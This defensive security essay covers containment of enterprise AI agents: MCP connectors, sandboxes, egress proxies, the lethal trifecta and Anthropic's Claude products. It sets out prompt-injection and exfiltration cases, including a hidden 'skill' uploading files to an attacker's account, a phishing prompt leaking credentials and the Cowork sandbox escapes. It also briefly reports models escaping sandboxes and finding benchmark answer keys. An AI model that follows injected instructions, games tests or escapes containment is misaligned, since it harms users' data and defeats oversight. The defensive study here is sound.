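# Isolating AI agents in enterprise systems: why complete isolation fails and how to design for a breach

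## What enterprise agents connect to, and what isolation means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it instructions and tools and executes the actions it picks. Companies use agents to write code, answer support tickets, chase invoices and search internal documents. Almost all of that work depends on connectors, the configured links between an agent and a service such as the email system, the customer database or a cloud provider. Isolation means limiting what a program can reach and what can reach it, and security teams have long used it to run software they do not fully trust. Completely isolating an agent makes it safe but nearly useless, because it removes the connections the agent needs for its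 work.

Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of those servers were missing from the company's central inventory. An engineer used to read the documentation of both systems, review the security and write the link between them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) observes that with MCP, a product manager can connect a data warehouse, an issue tracker, email and customer support without an engineer.

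### One request, from the user to the database

Suppose an account manager asks an agent to find customers with overdue invoices and post the list in the finance team's chat channel. The harness first assembles the model's context, a text containing the harness's standing instructions, the manager's request and a description of each available tool. Everything the model works with has to pass through this context.

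The model returns a structured request that names a tool, here an invoice search, and fills in its arguments. It does not open a connection itself. The harness decides whether to execute the call, perhaps after asking the manager for approval. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but it leaves the form of that check to whoever builds the harness.

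Next the harness passes the call to an MCP client, which connects to exactly one MCP server, a program that offers tools or data over the protocol. Since the July 2026 release, HTTP requests carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway between client and server can allow or refuse a particular tool without reading the message body. The server translates the request into a call to the billing application and attaches an access token, a credential that lets its holder use a service within a stated scope until it expires or someone revokes it. The application checks the token and returns the matching records through the server and client, and the harness adds them to the context. The model reads them and requests a second tool, which posts the list to the chat service through a different client and server.

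Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), no server should be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" another server, and the harness (which the protocol calls the "host") controls whatever passes between them. But the customer records still passed from the billing server to the chat server through the context, because the task required it. The separation between servers therefore depends on what the model writes into the arguments of its next call, and on whatever check the harness applies to them. Errico and colleagues note that nothing in a typical deployment validates or traces how data flows from one connected system to the next.

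### Local and remote servers

An MCP server can run on the user's machine or on the internet, and the risks differ. The client usually starts a local server as a subprocess with the user's permissions, so the server can open any files, keys and network connections that the user can. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact start command before running it, and recommends running the server in a sandbox with minimal default privileges. But the company's security team can read a local server's code and pin the version, so that the company runs the same code the team reviewed.

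A remote server has no direct access to the user's disk, but its operator can alter it at any moment. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a decision to trust a remote tool at installation may therefore no longer apply afterwards. The protocol treats change as normal and includes a notification for servers whose list of tools has changed, but users are often not told. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, describes servers that gain new capabilities or data access after approval without triggering a review. It also describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use with one that led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

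The NSA prefers local servers for private data. Running a server locally moves the risk onto a machine the company controls, where it can apply its own isolation tools. With a remote server, the company can only limit the data and tokens it sends, because it can't sandbox a program on someone else's computer.

### From process sandbox to virtual machine

A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can reach. The lightest kind applies to a single process and its descendants. The operating system lets them open only the files and make only the connections that a set of rules permits. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux are sandboxes of this kind. A container also gives the program its own view of the file system and running processes, so much of the host machine is invisible to it.

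Process sandboxes and containers both leave the program in contact with the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request for a file, memory or a connection. A flaw in the kernel can let code inside the sandbox take over the whole machine. This matters more for agents than for most software, because agents routinely write and run code that no one has reviewed. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* puts process sandboxes and containers in one class because both share the host's kernel, and which of the two is stronger probably depends as much on configuration as on design. gVisor provides stronger isolation by placing a second kernel, itself an ordinary program, between the code and the host to mediate the code's requests. A virtual machine is stronger still because it has a complete kernel of its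 own and is separated from the host by a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines.

All four tools work beneath the application, which gives them an advantage over checks in the harness. A harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot track the processes that the command then creates. NVIDIA reports that attackers commonly exploit this by calling a restricted tool through a permitted one. Operating-system rules apply to every process inside the sandbox, however it started. They do not apply to processes outside it, and many agent products sandbox only shell commands, so local MCP servers run unconfined.

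Stronger isolation also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, ran in a virtual machine, and corporate customers asked why their endpoint detection software could not monitor activity inside it. The software detected only a single opaque hypervisor process. None of the four tools checks content. A virtual machine with a permitted route to the company's email service lets the agent's emails through regardless of what they contain.

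### Segmentation, egress control and access tokens

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them. A firewall between zones typically allows or blocks traffic by address and port. Segmentation works well against lateral movement, in which an intruder uses access to one system to reach others, provided the intruder needs a connection that the rules forbid. An agent doesn't need a forbidden connection, because administrators have already opened a route to each service it uses. Errico and colleagues find that network isolation gives limited protection once an agent connects to several MCP servers, because the agent itself bridges the zones.

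*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-207, compares the situation to an airport, where passengers pass a security checkpoint and then mingle freely in the boarding area. The checkpoint cannot apply policy to traffic that has already passed it, so the zone behind it should be as small as possible. Even at the checkpoint, a network monitor registers only an encrypted connection to an AI provider, often through a delivery network that also carries unrelated services. Canale and Soulis point out that the monitor cannot identify which process opened the connection.

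Egress control restricts outbound traffic, usually through an allowlist that permits listed destinations and blocks all others. NVIDIA's security team counts it among its mandatory measures because it blocks the simplest ways of sending out data or giving an attacker remote access. The team also advises restricting domain-name lookups, which can themselves carry data. The NSA suggests a filtering proxy that admits specific addresses and methods instead of whole sites. This precision matters because allowing a domain also allows every function available there, which is why Anthropic's engineers, who first saw their allowlist as a filter on destinations, came to regard it as a "capability grant". If one of those functions stores a file in a stranger's account or fetches an address on request, the permitted service becomes an indirect path to a forbidden destination.

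The application at the far end of the connection checks access tokens, which can set limits that a firewall cannot, such as permission to read invoices but not to delete them. The application cannot learn from a token why a request was made. With an ordinary bearer token, it also cannot learn who is holding the token, which is how thieves have been able to use tokens stolen from cloud integrations. Under MCP's security guidance, much of which covers tokens, a server must refuse any token that was not issued for it, because passing tokens along defeats downstream controls and leaves misleading names in the logs. The guidance also recommends starting with a small scope and requesting more when a task requires it. This is least privilege, giving a program only the access its task needs. It reduces the blast radius, the harm still possible after a component fails or an attacker takes it over.

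Deployed servers may not follow these rules. The NSA complained in May 2026 that authorization in MCP was optional and that the specification left it to implementers to refresh and revoke tokens. The July release closed a few gaps, for instance by binding a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Perfect isolation would mean that only the information and effects someone intended could cross the boundary. An old result suggests that the difficulty in achieving this is not a lack of walls.

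Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on confidential data. The customer wants the answer and assurance that the program passes nothing to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson listed several ways the service could leak the data. It might store the data until the service's owner next calls it, write a file where the owner can find it, or send the owner a message. It might encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It might also open and close a file in a pattern that another program can detect, or vary its load on the machine so that a concurrent program can measure the slowdown.

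Lampson stopped the first of these by requiring that a confined program keep no memory between calls. For a program without memory, a single rule, which he named total isolation, is enough to stop the rest: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He declared this rule impractical because even reading a file requires a call to the operating system. He replaced it with a milder rule, transitivity, which lets a confined program call others if each is either confined too or trusted not to leak.

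Lampson sorted the channels into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the machine, which are not meant for communication. He thought careful system design could handle storage. For the other two, he proposed masking, in which the customer, not the program, determines what goes into the channel. For example, the customer computes the correct bill from a published price list, and the service may decline the job but may not change the amount.

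Masking is hard to apply to agents because their legitimate channels are the emails, tickets, code changes and chat messages that people employ them to produce. Customers can't work out beforehand exactly what an email should contain, and if they could, they wouldn't need the agent to write it. A company can narrow the channel by restricting the recipient, length or format, but free text sent to an outside address can still carry a lot of information. Covert channels probably matter less here because the legitimate ones carry so much more.

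Transitivity is nearly as hard to satisfy. The company would have to confine or trust each MCP server, the application behind it and any other program that reads the application's data. It can't confine a remote server run by another firm, so it would have to trust that server.

Lampson's problem also differs from that of isolating agents in two ways. First, he was concerned with leaks, and treated unauthorized changes to data as a problem that designers already knew how to solve. An agent with permission to edit records can ruin them without exceeding its authority, so a definition of isolation for agents has to include effects. Second, Lampson's adversary was the program's owner, but a third party can take control of an agent through a document or a message even if the agent's vendor is honest.

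### Eight services and 35 routes

A connection-level view misses many of the routes data can take through an agent. For example, an agent might be able to read eight services (email, calendar, support tickets, team chat, a code repository, a customer database, a document archive and a data warehouse) and write to the first five. It could move data from any of the eight to any of the five, which makes 40 pairs. Five of those pairs join a service to itself, leaving 35 routes from one service to a different one.

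An agent that can read *r* services and write to *w* of them has *w* × (*r* − 1) such routes. Adding a ninth service with both permissions would raise the count from 35 to 48. Removing the agent's write access to one of the original five would cut the count from 35 to 28, while disconnecting the data warehouse would cut it only to 30.

The firewall has eight connections to allow or block. A gateway that distinguishes reading tools from writing tools does better, with 13 switches, eight for reading and five for writing. But these switches cannot select routes. If the company wants the agent to email customers their account details and post news of code changes in the team chat, it must permit reading the customer database, sending email, reading the repository and posting to chat. Those four permissions also open a route from the customer database to the chat and another from the repository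 to email, so the agent could email source code to a customer even with every gateway rule working correctly.

To block the unwanted routes and keep the wanted ones, some component has to record where data came from and keep that record with the data until the agent writes it. Errico and colleagues propose such provenance tracking as one of their controls. It is difficult because the model rewrites what it reads, so a summary of a confidential document may share no phrases with the original.

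### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The 35 routes are more worrying because agents can follow instructions from people other than their users. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the text comes from something the agent looks up while working, such as a web page, a support ticket, a file in a repository or an MCP server's reply. This can happen because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text in its context, and models cannot reliably tell a user's wishes from a stranger's.

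Training has made models much harder to deceive. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When an attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt to earlier failures, the success rate rose to 5 to 6%. A support queue that accepts messages from anybody is closer to the second case, since an attacker can keep writing.

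The most dangerous arrangement combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named it the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content may be able to make the agent fetch private data and deliver it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers cite a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a local tool for running code. They conclude that the risk belongs to the session and not to any single server, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. Errico and colleagues describe the same pattern as three systems, one supplying the instruction, one holding the data and one receiving it, with the agent connecting systems that the attacker cannot reach directly.

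The agent with eight services meets the description several times over. Outsiders can put text into its email, calendar and tickets, most of the other services hold private data, and email can send that data to any address. Email alone is enough, because an inbox holds both confidential messages and messages from strangers, and the agent can forward the confidential ones to the strangers. This leak uses none of the 35 routes, because it begins and ends in the same service.

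Removing any one of the three capabilities breaks the trifecta, but the agent can no longer do the work that depended on it. A harness can also restrict an agent temporarily, by treating a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content and requiring approval for anything that might send data out. MCP lets servers label their tools as read-only or as reaching outside systems, which could help a harness decide when to require approval. But a dishonest server can mislabel its tools, and MCP's maintainers advise developers who need a guarantee to rely on network controls or sandboxing. The trifecta also covers only data theft, and an injected instruction could still make an agent delete a database even if the agent can't send data out.

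### Assume breach

If neither the isolation nor the model can be perfect, a designer can start by assuming that an attacker will gain control of some component, possibly the agent itself. This premise, called assume breach, predates agents. It is one of the foundations of zero trust, an approach to securing corporate networks that Rose and colleagues set out after years in which intruders who got past the outer firewall could move about inside almost unhindered. Zero trust treats the company's own network as though an attacker were already on it. Even when a request comes from an internal address, the system checks the identity of the user or program and the state of the device, then grants the least privilege that the task requires, for that session and that resource only. For an agent, the designer asks what it could still reach and alter if someone deceived it, rather than whether someone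 can. The checks help less here than against an ordinary intruder because a deceived agent has a genuine identity, a healthy device and a valid token, so the protection has to come mostly from limiting what that token permits.

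## Anthropic's three ways of containing Claude

Designers who assume a breach still have to decide where to put the limits. Anthropic, which trains the model Claude and sells agents built on it, published an account in May 2026 of how it contains three of them. claude.ai is a chat service that can also write and run code, Claude Code is a programming agent that works on the developer's own machine, and Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for office work. The engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but now they routinely grant it. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training has lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with each new permission, so containment has taken most of the engineering effort.

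Harm can come from attackers, from users who ask for something destructive without understanding it, and from the model itself, which sometimes does damage that nobody asked for. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognized a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Limits on the environment work the same way in all these cases. For example, no attacker, user or model can take a password from a sandbox that never contained it.

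### claude.ai: a temporary container

In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. The file system lasts for one session. Claude can access the files in that session and any connectors the user has added, but nothing on the user's computer. The user doesn't have to approve commands.

Because the user's machine was out of reach, Anthropic mainly had to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers away from one another's data. Cloud companies are familiar with this problem and with most of the work Anthropic did before launch, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services to each other. The reviewers concentrated on the parts Anthropic had written itself. They worried less about gVisor and seccomp (a Linux filter on the requests a program may make to the kernel) because skilled attackers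 had been testing both for years.

This isolation makes the agent less useful. Without a lasting workspace or access to the user's disk, it can analyze an uploaded spreadsheet, but it can't maintain a software project or organize a folder of contracts.

### Claude Code: a sandbox and a human approver

Claude Code has to work on the developer's machine, with the developer's files, shell and network. At launch it could read files freely but needed the developer's approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic considered this acceptable because developers can read shell commands and already install untrusted packages several times a week.

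Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. A user who has stopped reading the prompts therefore responds much like a careful one, except to the rare request that should be refused.

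Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. It lets the agent read files and write inside the project's folder, and it blocks network access by default. Within those limits the agent mostly runs without asking for permission, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions rather than prevented attacks. Still, a user who gets 16 prompts instead of 100 is more likely to read them, and the sandbox's limits apply even if nobody does. Anthropic also published the sandbox's source code so that outsiders can audit it.

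Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They have largely stopped checking each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. This depends on the user noticing problems, which gets harder as the agent writes longer and more ambitious commands, and harder still when one person runs several agents. The user's approval can also come too late. Researchers found that Claude Code read a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

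A newer feature, auto mode, hands many approvals to a classifier, a model that checks each command before it runs. The classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than it should to complete a task. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one of four such actions got through would be slightly over 50%. Anthropic therefore recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

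### The phishing exercise

On the Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at most about 6% of the time, even with 100 attempts. An internal Anthropic exercise had a very different result.

In February 2026 a researcher on an internal red team, a group that attacks its own company to find weaknesses, emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt looked like routine instructions for a task, but one of the setup steps was to read the file that held the employee's cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran it in Claude Code. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt.

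The exercise tested a single prompt, so 24 out of 25 isn't an estimate of how often phishing works in general. The result also doesn't contradict the benchmark. Anthropic's defenses in the model depend on what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. That may be a little generous to Claude, since some contractors would hesitate to send a credentials file to a stranger, but a company can't rely on them to hesitate.

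Asking for approval probably wouldn't have helped either, because the request would have gone to the employee the researcher had just persuaded. An egress control that blocks the outside address regardless of the reason would have worked, as would a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default but allows file reads, so as described it provides the egress control but not the file boundary. The egress control protects against this kind of phishing only if the employee can't switch it off, which is a reason for companies to have administrators set the rule.

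After the exercise, the researchers posted the working prompt in the company's chat system for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. The researchers then added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would show up in monitoring if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Claude Cowork: a virtual machine

Cowork's typical user is an office worker who, unlike a developer, can't read the commands they would be approving, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that never depended on the user's judgment. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel, files and processes. Anthropic says the only folders on the user's computer visible from inside it were the one the user selected and Claude's settings folder.

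The user's credentials stayed in the host computer's keychain. The virtual machine received a session token with reduced scope, which could be revoked without affecting the user's own access. The user had to decide which folder to share and which connectors to add. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete, and administrators can restrict which folders users may share. A compromised agent could still ruin the contents of a folder it had permission to change, and any connectors would extend its access beyond that folder.

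This design also removed a weakness of Claude Code. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. The original Cowork had no process that could grant such exceptions.

### What moved out of the virtual machine

Cowork originally ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, so whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the agent loop onto the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It judged the effect on security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network access the agent's code has.

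That is a fair description of code execution, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the loop on the host also reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local plugin MCP servers. An "application-layer permission system" enforces the limits on these activities. If Anthropic makes a mistake in its permission checks, a hypervisor no longer limits the damage. Since the company's engineers advise readers to be wary of components they build themselves, "minimal" seems to understate the change.

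Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine for more practical reasons. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when Anthropic updated the machine. Some also needed to connect to a database or another program on the host, which they couldn't do from inside. Cowork now treats a local server like any other software that the user chooses to install. Administrators who don't accept that risk can disable local MCP servers and desktop extensions on the devices they manage. The move didn't affect remote servers.

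Endpoint detection software can't see inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs after the fact, though it concedes that this isn't live monitoring. Moving the agent loop to the host probably made some of its file operations visible to that software again, but code inside the virtual machine remained hidden. Cloud sessions don't solve the problem, because they run on Anthropic's servers, where the customer has no endpoint software. The architecture overview advises companies whose compliance depends on endpoint visibility to account for this gap before they adopt Cowork.

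### The Windows case

In July 2026 researchers published two ways around Cowork's isolation. The security company Armadin described the first on July 1, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). On Windows, an Anthropic service passes requests from the desktop application to the virtual machine, and it accepts them only from software signed by Anthropic.

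Armadin ran its own code inside a legitimately signed program, so the signature check passed. The service didn't check which user a command would run as inside the virtual machine, or whether the request replaced the list of permitted domains. The researchers used these two omissions to get full administrative rights in the virtual machine and unrestricted network access from it.

The sandbox escape described in the reports was from an inner sandbox into the rest of the virtual machine, not from the virtual machine onto Windows, where the attack began. Armadin reported it to Anthropic on March 20. Four days later, Anthropic replied that it didn't qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

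Anthropic has a point, because an intruder who can already run code as the user usually doesn't need Cowork to read that user's files. But the objection overlooks that the intruder gains a virtual machine that has no egress limits and that endpoint software can't inspect. That is a good place to run code quietly, which is what Armadin had set out to do. SiliconANGLE mentions no fix. Armadin advised companies that don't need Cowork to uninstall the Claude desktop application, which removes the service.

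### The Mac case

Accomplish AI, another group of security researchers, disclosed the second escape on July 23 and named it SharedRoot. This one did reach the host. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* quotes the researcher Oren Yomtov, who connected a folder to a new Cowork session and sent one short message. The agent then read and wrote files outside that folder, all over the Mac, without a permission prompt. It could also reach login keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on Macs had been exposed.

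SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, also from July, describes the same case. It credits its information to TechRadar and names the same researchers and the same flaw, CVE-2026-46331. The term "zero-day", which means a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists, was misleading by the date of the disclosure, because TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that the flaw was fixed in mid-June, more than a month earlier.

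Two things had to go wrong. First, the flaw in the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine let an ordinary session user become root, the administrator account with full privileges. Second, Cowork had mounted the Mac's entire file system in the virtual machine with write permission, and relied on that same kernel to block every user except root. Once the agent became root, it could access any file the logged-in Mac user could. The hypervisor worked correctly throughout, but it didn't prevent this because Cowork had already shared the file system with the virtual machine.

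This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in May that nothing on the host was visible beyond the selected folder and the settings folder. The statement may have been true for the ordinary account the agent ran under, but it was not true for root in the version that Accomplish AI tested. A company that assumes breach has to plan for an intruder who becomes root.

The researchers set out to make the agent escape, so their demonstration doesn't support TechRadar's headline, which groups it with agents that escape on their own. It does show that someone who can get the agent to run the right code needs no further approval. A hostile document might also get the agent to run that code, if it got past the model's resistance to injected instructions.

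Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, according to The Next Web. The version of Cowork released afterwards ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but users who kept running it locally remained exposed unless they tightened the configuration. Accomplish AI recommended mounting only the folders that the user had connected, or at least making the larger mount read-only. With the narrower mount, it wrote, even an attacker with full root access inside the guest system could reach only the connected folders.

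### The move to the cloud

SharedRoot probably wasn't the main reason for the move. *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (Dotson, 2026) reported the expansion on July 7, sixteen days before the disclosure. In October, Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg gave other reasons, reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026). He said users disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and that work stopped when they closed the laptop.

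The new design changes the boundary that failed. Each session gets its own sandbox on Anthropic's servers, which is destroyed when the session ends. All outbound traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, so an agent that gained root access inside it still couldn't change the list of permitted destinations. According to the Anthropic overview, the sandbox can't reach private network addresses, and connector tokens never enter it. The sandbox holds only session tokens, which expire within hours. For Enterprise customers, network access is off by default.

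Cowork has therefore come to resemble claude.ai, and the two products are merging. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced on October 23 that the combined version was generally available to Enterprise customers. Unlike the original claude.ai container, Cowork can still use files on the user's computer. The sandbox requests them from the desktop application instead of mounting the disk. The application serves only connected folders and checks each call against the user's permissions. If it is offline, the session can't reach the computer.

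Since October 6, new Cowork tasks on the individual Pro and Max plans have run only in the cloud, and users can't opt out. Files that a local session could have handled on the device now go to Anthropic for processing. *Cowork nur noch in der Cloud* (Cornelißen, 2026) discusses the consequences for European users who let Cowork work on folders of customer data. That date didn't apply to Team and Enterprise plans, and the architecture overview still lists local execution for existing desktop deployments. Companies that use local execution should find out which parts of the disk their version mounts in the virtual machine.

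### Did the standard tools hold?

Anthropic's engineers concluded from their three products that "the standard primitives held while our own work around them exposed flaws." By standard primitives they mean hypervisors, system-call filters and container runtimes. Their main example of a failure was their own proxy, which let files leave through Anthropic's API.

Several later findings fit the lesson. Armadin's case was a failure of Anthropic's own Windows service. On macOS, Cowork checked that its virtual machine's disk image was present and had the right version marker before starting it, but didn't check whether somebody had altered the contents, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-7574*. An attacker who could already run code as the user could plant something in the image that would survive restarts. The record rates this flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity, even though it has the same precondition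 that led Anthropic to dismiss Armadin's report. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) records a sandbox escape caused by Claude Code's own handling of Git working folders, not by a fault in Seatbelt.

SharedRoot fits this pattern less well, because the first thing to fail was the Linux kernel, which is as widely used and closely studied as any software. Anthropic can reply that its list of dependable parts doesn't include guest kernels. It says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent became root. The engineers deliberately kept the other four simple because they were relying on those two. That design was sound, but Anthropic also chose to mount the Mac's files in a way that left only the guest kernel protecting them. When the kernel failed, the compromise could therefore spread from the virtual machine to the Mac.

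In a clearer counterexample from October, the boundary between a virtual machine and its host itself failed, though the case didn't involve an Anthropic product. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a kernel flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory. The exploit worked in the live sandboxes of the cloud company Vercel, but researchers managed to run code on the host only in laboratory tests.

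Anthropic's lesson holds for its products up to May 2026, but it is less reliable as a prediction. It is still sensible to choose a mature hypervisor over a homemade one, since mature components probably fail less often. When one does fail, though, every company that relies on it is exposed at the same time. In the cloud, a flaw in the host could also expose the data of other customers whose sandboxes run on the same machine.

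## Data leaving through approved destinations: Claude Cowork and Vercel Sandbox

In January 2026, six months before the two Cowork escapes became public, a different group of researchers got files out of Cowork without breaking its isolation. The files went to an Anthropic address that Cowork was allowed to contact.

### How an egress proxy decides

An egress proxy enforces the allowlist, but it can read little of most web traffic because that traffic is encrypted. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how this works in Vercel Sandbox, which runs untrusted code in small virtual machines. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the virtual machine, and all outbound connections and domain-name lookups pass through it. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it sends the name of the server it is connecting to before encryption begins.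 The firewall compares that name with the allowlist and checks the IP address against lists of permitted and forbidden ranges. If both are acceptable, it connects the program to the server and leaves the rest of the traffic encrypted.

The firewall can therefore identify the server the program connects to, but not what the program requests. The encrypted part of the request contains both the function name and the key that identifies the account. One agent might send a question to a language model under its employer's account while another uploads a spreadsheet to a stranger's account. If both use Anthropic's API, the firewall can't distinguish the two connections.

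A proxy can inspect more of the traffic by decrypting it. Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only for domains the customer selects, using certificates it creates for each sandbox. It can then match requests by path, method or headers, and either add a key to them or forward them to an endpoint the customer trusts.

### The Cowork upload

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only a short list of domains. Anthropic's API had to be on the list because Cowork needs it to call the model.

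Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The researchers connected Cowork to a folder of confidential real estate files and gave it a document disguised as a "skill", a file of reusable instructions for the agent. Hidden text in the document contained instructions and a key to an Anthropic account that stood in for an attacker's. When the user asked for an analysis of the folder, Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to that account without asking for approval. The estimate included financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

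In the blog entry *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) points out that the list of domains was meant to protect users from this kind of theft. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy had checked the destination, found it on the list and let the upload through.

The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, PromptArmor got Opus 4.5, which resists injected instructions better, to upload customer records. These demonstrations don't show how often an attack would succeed, but the proxy would have let through any such upload the model attempted.

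The flaw was older than Cowork. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in claude.ai, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) instead places the original discovery in Claude Code, in October 2025. On either account, Anthropic knew about the leak when it released Cowork, a product for office workers. It advised them not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, while encouraging them to use it to organize their desktops. It also asked them to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", which Willison thought unfair to people who don't program.

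The custom proxy that Anthropic's engineers blame applied its rule correctly, and a well-tested commercial product with the same list of names would also have let the upload through. In the phishing exercise the instruction came from the user, but here it came from hidden text in a document, which defenses against prompt injection are supposed to detect. The engineers nevertheless write that defenses in the model had nothing anomalous to catch in either case.

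### The fix inside the virtual machine

At the time, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access. The fix Anthropic described in May restricts the upload instead. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests made with an attacker's key. An injected instruction might still cause an upload, but the file would go to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read it.

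The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address for the caller. Without this block, the sandbox could reach an attacker through Anthropic's servers while contacting only Anthropic itself.

Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not perform it. The server receives an upload made with the attacker's key as an ordinary upload by a customer with a valid key. Nothing in the request distinguishes a Cowork session from any other program that calls the API. The virtual machine has its own token, so a check there can detect a different key that doesn't belong to the session.

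This reasoning rules out running the check on Anthropic's servers, but not on the user's computer outside the virtual machine. Vercel's firewall runs on the host and can still identify which sandbox opened each connection. A proxy inside the virtual machine is more exposed to a compromised agent, and the July disclosures described two ways to become root there. An agent with root access could presumably disable or bypass the proxy, and the allowlist would still permit traffic to Anthropic's API. The outbound proxy for Cowork's newer cloud sessions runs outside the sandbox, which is a safer place for such a check.

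Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass the network egress controls, a fact it calls "documented but easy to miss". A request for a web page can carry data in the address, so a company that tightens only the allowlist may still leak data this way. The Alliance recommends disabling web search unless users explicitly need it.

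### Vercel Sandbox and the crafted certificate

In October 2026 the security startup AIR published a way to leak data from Vercel Sandbox that also went through an approved server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the researchers exploited how servers handle digital certificates, the files programs use to prove their identity to each other. Code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made certificate, which caused that server to send a request carrying the data to a server the attacker controlled. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so "everything looked fine" from its side, according to AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman.

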